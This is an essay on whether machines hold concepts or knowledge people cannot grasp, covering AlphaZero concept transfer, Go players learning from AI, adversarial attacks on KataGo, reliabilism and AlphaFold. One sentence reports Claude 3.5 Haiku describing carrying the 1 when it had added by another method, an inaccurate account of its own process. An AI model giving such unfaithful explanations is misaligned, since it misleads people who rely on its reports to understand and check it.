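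McGinn argued that people cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We learn about experiences only through introspection and about the brain only through the senses, and he thought that no human way of forming concepts could connect the two. Critics reply that people have formed concepts of many things that neither the senses nor introspection reveal, such as electromagnetic fields.

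Because McGinn defines closure relative to a type of mind, a machine that forms concepts differently could grasp something that we cannot. This would be hard to show. The best evidence would be a machine that kept succeeding at a task while people failed to learn its method, even with good teaching and plenty of time. But people would also fail if the concept were merely too large for them.

### Knowledge that requires a kind of experience

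Nagel's better-known example, from "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), concerns knowledge that depends on having a certain kind of experience. Many bats find their way by shrieking and listening to the echoes. A person can learn exactly how this works, including what every nerve cell does, and still not know what it is like for the bat. If you imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, you learn only what it would be like for *you* to behave as a bat does.

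Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, could leave and see red by looking at a tomato. Nobody can experience echolocation as a bat does. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues, and Nagel accepted that knowing what this is like might help someone roughly imagine the bat's experience. He inferred that there are probably facts about experience that no human language can express. Someone who thinks Mary gains only an ability or acquaintance when she sees red can accept that the bat has something we lack without agreeing that it is a fact.

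Whether the bat example extends to machines depends on whether machines have experiences. If a system that controls a power grid had experiences of voltage and load, it might know what they were like, and we would probably find them harder to grasp than the bat's, since the bat's nervous system resembles ours. If the system has no experiences, there is nothing of this kind for it to know. It would balance the grid equally well in either case, so we can't infer from its skill whether it has experiences.

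### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. M is everything that machines represent, and H is everything that humans represent. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both represent, H − M is what only humans represent, and M − H is what only machines represent.

Some of the overlap between human and machine concepts is well documented in chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Tom McGrath and colleagues showed that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, though it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Many of these concepts appeared at about the same stage of training when its knowledge of openings improved rapidly.

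*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) also provides some evidence that machine concepts differ from human ones. It studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which Lomasov and colleagues describe as a drift toward "alien representations". But the deeper layers might hold the human concepts in a form that their method missed, or might have discarded them after using them to choose a move.

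The standard example of M − H is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which AlphaGo won. The move was a "shoulder hit", which presses an opposing stone from diagonally above. Players learn from childhood to make it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, an experienced player explaining the game to his colleagues paused, and the group spent the next hour or two discussing what the plan might be.

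Anyone could have put a stone on that point, but people lacked a reason to. Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that nobody yet understands the general concept behind it. Both could be right, because players can learn when such a move works without knowing what led AlphaGo to choose it.

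Kim's diagram doesn't show why a concept might be in M − H. A concept that people lack only a name for and a concept that people could never grasp would both fall there. To tell them apart, someone has to find a concept in that region and try to teach it to people.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another to help with a task. They represented each concept in AlphaZero's network as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out a pattern of activation.

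The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one. AlphaZero had learned whatever explained the disagreement late in its training, so that knowledge was more likely to be advanced.

AlphaZero's search explores many continuations from each position. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the continuation that AlphaZero judged best with those along worse ones. They then looked for a vector v that gave a higher score to the best line at every step, where the score is

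v · z = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

and z is the list of activations. For example, if the activations are (4, 5, 1) on the best line and (4, 3, 1) on a worse one, the vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 3. Among all the vectors that work, the method picks the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which usually leaves most of them at zero and so excludes irrelevant information. In positions where the point of a plan is to prevent something, the method reverses the comparison and looks for a pattern that the best line avoids.

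Most vectors found in this way were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. If it didn't improve, they discarded the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

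The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector by combining k patterns from one set or the other. The novelty score was

(error using patterns from human games) − (error using patterns from AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. So about 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

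The researchers also counted how many independent patterns each set of games produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the grandmasters' games produced 7,857, a difference of about 5%. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games don't. But games record only the moves people played. A grandmaster might have considered an idea many times and rejected it as too risky, and the filter would still count it as new.

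### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and finally tried a new set based on the same concepts. Each set covered three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last test at random, and did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

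The 2023 preprint reports scores as percentages. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the number of puzzles solved.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
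| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The journal version prints the last result as 7 of 15. This is probably a misprint, because the 6-point gain beside it and the preprint's 44% both fit 7 of 16. The fourth grandmaster therefore appears to have improved by only one puzzle.

Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, which they call statistically significant, with a standard error (an estimate of how much an average would vary by chance) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these results, which makes the average gain at most about 2.7 times its standard error instead of seven times.

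The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and then took the same final test. If such a group had improved as much, the explanation would be that studying AlphaZero's moves leads players to look for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for unusual ideas. They did make such a comparison for the student network, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions. But it also did better on random positions, so some of what it learned was probably not specific to the concept.

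The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so players who agree with it more often are probably playing better. But a position can have more than one good move, and a grandmaster who chose a different good move would have received no credit. The results show most directly that the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves.

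### What was new about AlphaZero's ideas

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could advance and attack it, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time drew the pawn forward, which weakened the protection of Black's king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn has advanced, and would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

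Every part of this plan is familiar to strong players, who provoke weaknesses and sometimes sacrifice queens, and they can follow the plan once they see it. The grandmaster who studied this concept was surprised to see these parts combined, and to see them used in a position where a player following general principles would do something else. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first and two of the four later.

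Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They linked the concept to gaining space on the board and recapturing pieces, but this is far from a definition. If the grandmaster learned the concept, he or she did so from examples and may have gained only know-how. The vector also may not correspond to any single idea, and the grandmaster may have learned several smaller things.

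The study therefore gives modest evidence that some of what AlphaZero knows was new to the best human players and that they could learn it. It could not have provided evidence of concepts that people cannot grasp, because Schut and colleagues chose concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples and then tested them on the people most likely to understand them. If AlphaZero has concepts that people can't learn, they might have been among the 97.6% that the first filter removed, along with many meaningless ones.

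### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go games provide evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any person, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available.

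The quality of play changed little for 66 years. It then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and other strong programs became available in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before the strong programs appeared, moves that departed from every earlier recorded game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower.

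The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves had also improved.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that appeared in no earlier game, so players could hardly have memorised what to do next. They still played better than before at moves 21 to 50.
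- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations. These had improved as well.

So players seem to have learned something general that they could apply in new positions. The study doesn't show what it was, or whether it matches anything in the programs. Because the study compares the same profession before and after 2016, something else could have changed at the same time, but the programs are the most likely cause because the change was sudden and followed decades of little progress. KataGo's evaluations are also not an entirely independent measure, because players who trained with similar programs may have picked up preferences that are also built into KataGo.

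Go programs knew things that even the best players had not discovered after many centuries of human study, and that people might never have discovered unaided. But once people could study the programs, they learned some of these things within a few years, as we would expect if the concepts could be learned from examples.

A difference between how people and machines play doesn't by itself show that people lack a concept, because people sometimes understand a machine's idea and choose not to use it. Libratus, a poker program that beat leading professionals in 2017, often bet many times the amount already in the pot. Good players knew about such bets but associated them with bad play. After losing to Libratus, they began to use them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues about a risky opening that a program called Diplodocus played as Germany. He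 understands the opening and suspects it would improve his average results, but he doesn't play it in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might have won.

### Whether we need new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words to understand AI systems. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would otherwise take a sentence or more to describe. We lack such words for most of what a network represents, and borrowing familiar ones can mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found that the activity of a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called the unit the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment_M", to remind people that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked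 out.

They also show how to teach a language model a new word. The method adds an entry to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers, and trains only those numbers, using examples of better and worse answers to prompts that contain the word. They made one word that controlled the length of answers and another that made answers more varied. A third word stood for what the model itself rated as a good answer, and the researchers could use it to see what such answers were like.

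The opposing view is that people can describe any unfamiliar concept a model has by combining familiar words, even if the description is long. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede that this may be possible, but argue that long descriptions are impractical. Someone who had to describe a house each time they mentioned one would find it hard to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to invent words, but it supports only the modest idea that machines have concepts with no names yet.

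A new word also doesn't guarantee that people grasp the concept it names. Researchers could coin "zorv" for whatever pattern of activation led AlphaGo to play move 37, and use the word to discuss when the pattern occurs. They still wouldn't know any more about why the move was good. For a concept that people learn from examples, the word becomes useful once it labels examples they can study.

In a follow-up later in 2025, "Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization", John Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain in ordinary English what their new words meant. To check an explanation, they replaced the new word in a prompt with the explanation and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed this test and also made sense to people. But they also found "machine-only synonyms", words that affected a model much as the new word did, although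 people would see no connection between the two.

The model may group ideas differently from people, so that two words that seem unrelated to us are close in meaning for it. Or the second word may affect the model by accident. Hewitt and colleagues note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and we wouldn't say that such a word expresses a concept. To support the first interpretation, researchers would need to show that the two words have similar effects in many different sentences, including when they combine with other words. Even then, people might learn the unfamiliar grouping, as they learn idioms in a foreign language.

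### Fazi on incommensurability

Fazi makes a stronger claim than Hewitt and colleagues. She argues that the abstractions of people and machines are incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists for comparing them. A person recognises a handwritten zero because it looks like an upright oval, while a network detects complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels, represented as tables of numbers, that no person would or could have picked out. In her view, people can share an abstraction only if they have some experience in common, and people and machines have none.

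Fazi takes the term "incommensurable" from Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who argued in 1962 that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable. Davidson's argument was partly a response to them. He observed that Kuhn explained very well, in modern English, what scientists had thought before a revolution, which suggests that their concepts could be translated. Fazi's case is harder to dismiss this way, because nobody has yet explained equally well what a large network does.

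Fazi's premise about shared experience seems too strong. People born blind learn a great deal about how things look without sighted people's experiences. The grandmasters shared no experience with AlphaZero either, but both had the chessboard, and AlphaZero's moves were enough for the grandmasters to learn from. The evidence that different networks place many of the same things close together also suggests that some standards of comparison exist. Fazi could answer that the grandmasters learned which moves to make without acquiring the abstraction that produced them. Schut and colleagues had difficulty saying what united their puzzles, which gives this answer some support.

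But people might still be able to grasp machine concepts even if Fazi is right that the abstractions are incommensurable. The word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Yet we can say that the diagonal is between 1.41 and 1.42 times as long as the side, and calculate the ratio as precisely as we like. Fazi accepts that people can compare their concepts with a machine's, though she expects any comparison to remain partial.

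## Whether knowledge needs reasons that someone can follow

A machine's conclusion can be easy to understand even when its grounds are not. A doctor knows what "this patient will probably have a stroke" means, but if a network reached that conclusion by combining thousands of numbers from a scan, she may not see why she should believe it. The technology and philosophy writer David Weinberger argued in 2017 that such cases change what knowledge is. Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We’ll Never Understand*, quotes his claim that computer-based justification is "not at all like human justification. It is alien". Weinberger added that alien doesn't mean wrong, and that machines may be closer to the truth than people ever could be.

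Weinberger's argument starts from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. If a belief's justification lies in a model nobody can understand, we must either do without that belief or accept a kind of knowledge whose justification no person can give. He notes that we already do without some knowledge, since courts exclude certain evidence to discourage police from gathering it illegally. But that rule only limits what the court may use. A judge who excludes an illegally recorded confession may still know that the defendant is guilty.

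Weinberger also confuses how a machine produced an answer with why a person should believe it. Few people who press the square root key on a calculator could describe its method, but they believe the result because they know calculators are reliable. The harder question is whether such a reason is enough when nobody can explain how the machine got its answer.

### Norman, Truetemp and the chicken-sexer

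Philosophers argued about people who get right answers without knowing how they do it, long before they argued about neural networks. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects. Norman has no evidence about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour held that this belief isn't justified, because from Norman's own point of view it is no better than a hunch. Internalists conclude that a reliable process isn't enough for justification.

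In a 1990 example from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and never wonders why such thoughts occur to him. Lehrer held that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature, because he has no idea that the information is correct.

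Some reliabilists accept that Norman and Truetemp have knowledge. Alvin Goldman, who did the most to develop reliabilism, argued instead that Norman should have doubted his hunch, because people don't generally have such powers. On this view, a reliable process doesn't justify a belief if the believer had good grounds for giving it up. This explains BonJour's verdict, but it makes justification depend partly on what Norman could work out for himself, which is close to what internalists wanted.

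People's reactions to these cases are also unstable. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that people were more willing to say Truetemp knows the temperature just after reading about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing just after reading about someone who clearly had it.

People usually judge the chicken-sexer's case more favourably. Hatcheries employ chicken-sexers who can sort about a thousand newly hatched chicks an hour by sex, with very few mistakes. In the version philosophers tell, the expert can't say what she looks for, or thinks she uses her eyes when she really uses her nose. Most people would say that she knows which chicks are male, and reliabilists take this as support for their view. Internalists answer that she does have a reason she can state, since she knows from her employer's checks that she is nearly always right. A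 beginner with the same talent, on her first day and with no feedback, would lack that reason, as Norman does.

Real chicken-sexing is less mysterious than the story suggests. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave novices brief instructions on where to look and what shape to look for. The novices' accuracy on a set of test pictures rose from slightly better than guessing to about the level of experts.

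Like the chicken-sexer, a network that classifies scans has learned from corrections on many examples without having to state a rule. But she knows that she is good at her job, while the network usually has no information about its own record. In that respect it is more like Truetemp. Unlike Truetemp's surgeon, who told nobody, the people who built the network can test it and publish the results.

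A user who has read a network's published results is in a better position than Norman. Suppose Norman writes down his next 200 hunches about the President, checks them against the newspapers and finds that all were right. If his true error rate were more than about 1.5%, the chance of this would be below 5% (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). He still has no idea how his power works, but he now has a good reason to trust similar hunches, and an internalist can accept it. A doctor who has read a network's test results has the same kind of reason. It is a familiar one, since people have always judged instruments and advisers by their records. Internalists and reliabilists would still disagree about whether a user who trusts the network without knowing its record has knowledge, and about whether the network itself knows anything.

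### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat the relevant elements as the steps of a justification. A person may not know these steps because the computer discards them too quickly to see, or because there are too many to check even with a complete record. Opacity also depends on the person. Someone who understands a chip's basic circuits could account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do this for a large climate simulation.

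Humphreys thought people can't follow a simulation's steps because computers run too fast. If a simulation ran slowly enough, a person could in principle examine each step. Slowing it down helps when scientists wrote its equations, because each step applies something they understand. It helps much less with a neural network that reads medical scans, because the network's multiplications don't correspond to steps in any argument a doctor would recognise.

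### A proof that nobody could survey

The first important dispute about opaque justification concerned the proof of the four-colour theorem that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced in 1976. They reasoned that if any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and that it would have to contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

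In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof had made mathematics partly empirical:

1. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, which means that they can go through it and see that the conclusion follows.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of this proof.
3. So mathematicians accept that part because they believe that the computer and its program worked properly.
4. Their evidence for this belief comes from experience with computers.
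5. So their knowledge of the theorem depends partly on experience, as knowledge in physics does.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary mathematical genius on Mars. The other Martians check many of Simon's results, always find them correct, and eventually start writing "Simon says" in their proofs in place of arguments. Tymoczko thought "by computer" has the same logical form, although we have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

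Paul Teller replied in 1980 that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. People survey a proof to check it, and a computer gives them another way to check. One can also object that mathematicians have always depended on experience. Someone halfway through a long proof trusts her memory that she checked the earlier pages. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, runs to roughly 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and probably nobody has checked all of it. If the fifth step shows that mathematics is partly empirical, then mathematics was already partly empirical before computers. Tymoczko could answer that at least one person had followed each page.

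Appel and Haken could explain why a correct run of their program would establish the theorem, but a network's output comes with no such explanation. So a scientist who accepts a network's prediction because its earlier predictions were right is more like the Martians than Appel and Haken were.

### The AlphaFold trilemma

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. By 2020 the main archive of protein structures contained about 170,000, most of them from slow and expensive experiments. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, and its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper had shared a Nobel Prize. Scientists often use these predictions without testing them. Zakharova (2024) argues in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that this forces us to give up at least one of three plausible claims:

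1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction isn't scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Suppose an untested AlphaFold structure prediction is scientific knowledge, as the first claim allows. The second claim then requires the prediction to follow from a principle that is also scientific knowledge. But scientists have no general principle of protein folding, so the only candidate is whatever AlphaFold learned in training, which nobody can decode. Some scientific knowledge would then be strongly opaque, contrary to the third claim.

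Zakharova supports the second claim with two examples. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. A "science guru" who kept correctly predicting future Nobel-worthy discoveries wouldn't have scientific knowledge of them. If the guru did, we would have to award the guru the prizes. The third claim seems right because it would be absurd to count whatever information was locked inside a black box that fell out of the sky as part of science.

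She nevertheless rejects the third claim. She draws on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise, and that no individual needs to have it in mind. Such knowledge must be statable as a proposition, have passed through methods that tend to filter out falsehoods, and feed into further research or decisions. A reviewed book in a library can contain knowledge in this sense even if nobody remembers what is in it. Zakharova goes further and drops the requirement that someone be able to read it. On her view, AlphaFold's principle of folding can be known to science even if no scientist knows it.

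But anyone can open the library book and find the proposition, whereas nobody can state AlphaFold's principle, so it is unclear whether it meets even the first condition. AlphaFold may also have no such principle. Zakharova acknowledges that it might rely on shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins fold, but assumes otherwise for the sake of argument. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) gives her assumption some support. Many philosophers think a scientific theory's success is best explained by its being roughly true, and the paper argues that AlphaFold2's success similarly suggests that it accurately represents important aspects of proteins. But the network that predicted planetary orbits so well showed no sign of having learned the law of gravity.

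It seems better to weaken the second claim. Zakharova considers a version that also accepts predictions drawn from enough data by suitable methods for filtering out errors. This version would accept AlphaFold's predictions and exclude the guru's, because the guru's methods are unknown. She objects that it only restates AlphaFold's reliability, without connecting the predictions to a known principle. But someone who accepts the weaker version thinks a prediction can count as knowledge without such a connection.

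She also compares trusting a prediction because of AlphaFold's success rate to claiming to know that a lottery ticket will lose because nearly all tickets do. The comparison is unfair. The odds are the same for every ticket, so nothing about a particular ticket affects what its owner believes, but AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein's sequence. The program also estimates how accurate each part of the predicted structure is likely to be. A prediction is more like the result of a good medical test, from which a patient can learn something about her own case even if her doctor can't explain the chemistry.

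### Knowing that and understanding why

Someone can know a protein's structure without understanding why it has that structure. An article from 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, points out that AlphaFold predicts structures but doesn't explain the mechanism of folding. A biologist who trusts the prediction may know that a protein has a groove where a drug could bind. If she also understood the mechanism, she could work out how replacing one amino acid with another would change the groove, and notice when a prediction didn't make sense.

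Someone can know the cause of something without understanding it. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a child learns from a parent that faulty wiring caused the fire that destroyed their house. The child knows why the house burned down but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Similarly, a network might identify the cause of a disease, and its users might then know the cause without understanding how it produces the symptoms.

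Weinberger thinks we may often have to settle for this. In his blog post *Alien knowledge* (2017), he wrote, "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it." In an excerpt from his later book, presented by the Berkman Klein Center in *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), he similarly argues against insisting that we always understand how things happen. Medicine has often worked without such understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane explained it in 1971.

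The aspirin case also suggests that a lack of understanding can be temporary. Go players have already learned from programs whose moves first baffled them, and Dharna and colleagues report that models can now explain their actions in English. If a player could check such an explanation on the board, it could give them a good reason for the move even if the program had chosen the move in another way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had added by a different method.

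### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Formanek defend computational reliabilism, on which people are justified in believing a computer's results if a reliable process produced them. Nobody has to survey the process. The evidence that it is reliable comes from outside it, and they list four sources for computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results fit the world
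- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the model's assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful simulations of the same kind
- the knowledge of experts

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning. Evidence of reliability now includes a program's technical performance, how well it incorporates scientific concepts and theories, and whether it survives testing and debate among researchers. Durán compares this with a microscope, where our confidence in an observation comes from the laws of optics, the observer's training and a scientific community that can accept or reject it.

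His example of what goes wrong without such support is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which roughly 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954, nearly as high as the network that told men's retinas from women's. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

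Durán denies that this justifies believing that anyone is a criminal. The network used no theory or even concept of criminality, and a badly mistaken model can still be highly accurate, as Ptolemy's astronomy was. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggest that the network had mostly learned to recognise a slight smile. If so, it could reliably sort those photographs but not identify criminals.

Zakharova doubts that computational reliabilism covers AlphaFold, because scientists can't validate a prediction about an unknown structure or compare it with a theory of folding. But a regular contest called CASP tests programs on structures that laboratories have determined and not yet published. AlphaFold's success there is good evidence that its predictions are also reliable for similar proteins.

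Another worry is about trust between researchers. Scientists constantly rely on colleagues who understand methods they don't. Inkeri Koskinen has argued that there may be nobody who understands everything an opaque network has learned, and so nobody to trust in this way. *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample and denies that relying on such systems creates a new problem.

Humphreys raised a different problem for reliabilists. A program may be nearly always right and still make a mistake so bad that we should stop trusting it. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), Durán replies that we should first run the program again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck. If it does, some evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, the NarxCare system wrongly flagged a patient as a drug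 abuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Its developers had not checked for this.

Running NarxCare again on the same records would presumably have repeated the error. That would show the error was systematic, but not how many other patients it affected. NarxCare could be highly reliable for most people and very unreliable for those whose pets take controlled drugs.

### Reliable at what, and over which cases?

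This is an instance of the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. Only a type of process can be right most of the time, and each belief comes from a process that belongs to many types. A woman who sees a dog across a park at dusk is using her eyesight, using her eyesight in poor light, and recognising an animal at a distance in poor light. These types have different success rates, and reliabilists need to say which type determines whether her belief is justified. If they choose a type so narrow that it includes only this case, its success rate is 100% or zero, and every true belief counts as justified.

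Software that is reliable on one task can fail on a slightly different one. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because of software that had been reliable on Ariane 4's flights. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the 16 bits the program had reserved for it, so the navigation system failed.

Reliability can also depend on how common something is. Suppose that a classifier like Wu and Zhang's labelled 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else correctly. About 730 of their 1,850 photographs showed criminals, so it would correctly flag about 694 people and wrongly flag 56. Someone it flagged would then be a criminal about 93% of the time. In a population where only 1% are criminals, the figure would be

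(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16,

or about 16%. The network and its error rates are the same in both cases, but the belief "this person is a criminal" would usually be right in one and usually wrong in the other.

Durán follows William Alston, who called an instrument reliable if it would usually give good results over "an appropriate range of cases". A natural choice is the range that users typically meet. A network that recognises school buses on the road may be reliable by this standard, even though Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed in 2019 that such networks often misidentified overturned buses. But the typical cases can change, especially when someone is deliberately looking for the network's mistakes.

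### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, which researchers used to measure how human Go had improved, is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They let this attacker consult KataGo's network while planning its moves. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

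Even amateurs beat the attacker at Go. It wins against KataGo by luring it into forming a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness:

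- KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attacks to its training. The original attacker then stopped winning, but a new one won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A fresh attacker then won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo's defence.
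- They built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. Ring attacks beat it too.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is probably responsible. A program that always plays against an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to discover it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and people find them all easy to handle. KataGo had learned to deal with particular rings without learning whatever an amateur learns about rings in general.

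A player who believes KataGo's judgement that White is winning an ordinary game will nearly always be right, so reliabilists can say that the belief is justified, except when someone is using the ring attack. But before 2022, a player couldn't have learned about this exception from KataGo's record, because the games in it hadn't exposed the weakness. Reasons might have helped, because a professional who calls a group of stones safe can explain why, and an amateur who knows about rings could spot a mistake in the explanation. Even if knowledge doesn't require reasons that someone can follow, such reasons can help people find out where a reliable process stops being reliable.

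### What a user can learn from a model

Most people who ask a language model a question have not seen how well it does on tests of similar questions. They believe the answer much as they would believe a person. In the master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) asks whether these people can gain knowledge from the model's testimony.

He starts with testimony from people. Suppose a friend who is usually right tells you the main road is closed, and you believe her. Then suppose you hear it instead from a new neighbour you know nothing about. Reductionists about testimony think you need positive reasons to trust a speaker, so your belief is justified only in the friend's case. Anti-reductionists think you may trust the neighbour too, as long as you have no reason for doubt. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, holds that a hearer should always assess whether a speaker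 is sincere and competent, and that trusting without doing so is gullible.

DuVall concludes that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that none of the main theories justifies believing something merely because a model has said it. One obvious difficulty is that a sincere speaker says what she believes, and if a model has no beliefs, its statements can't be sincere or insincere.

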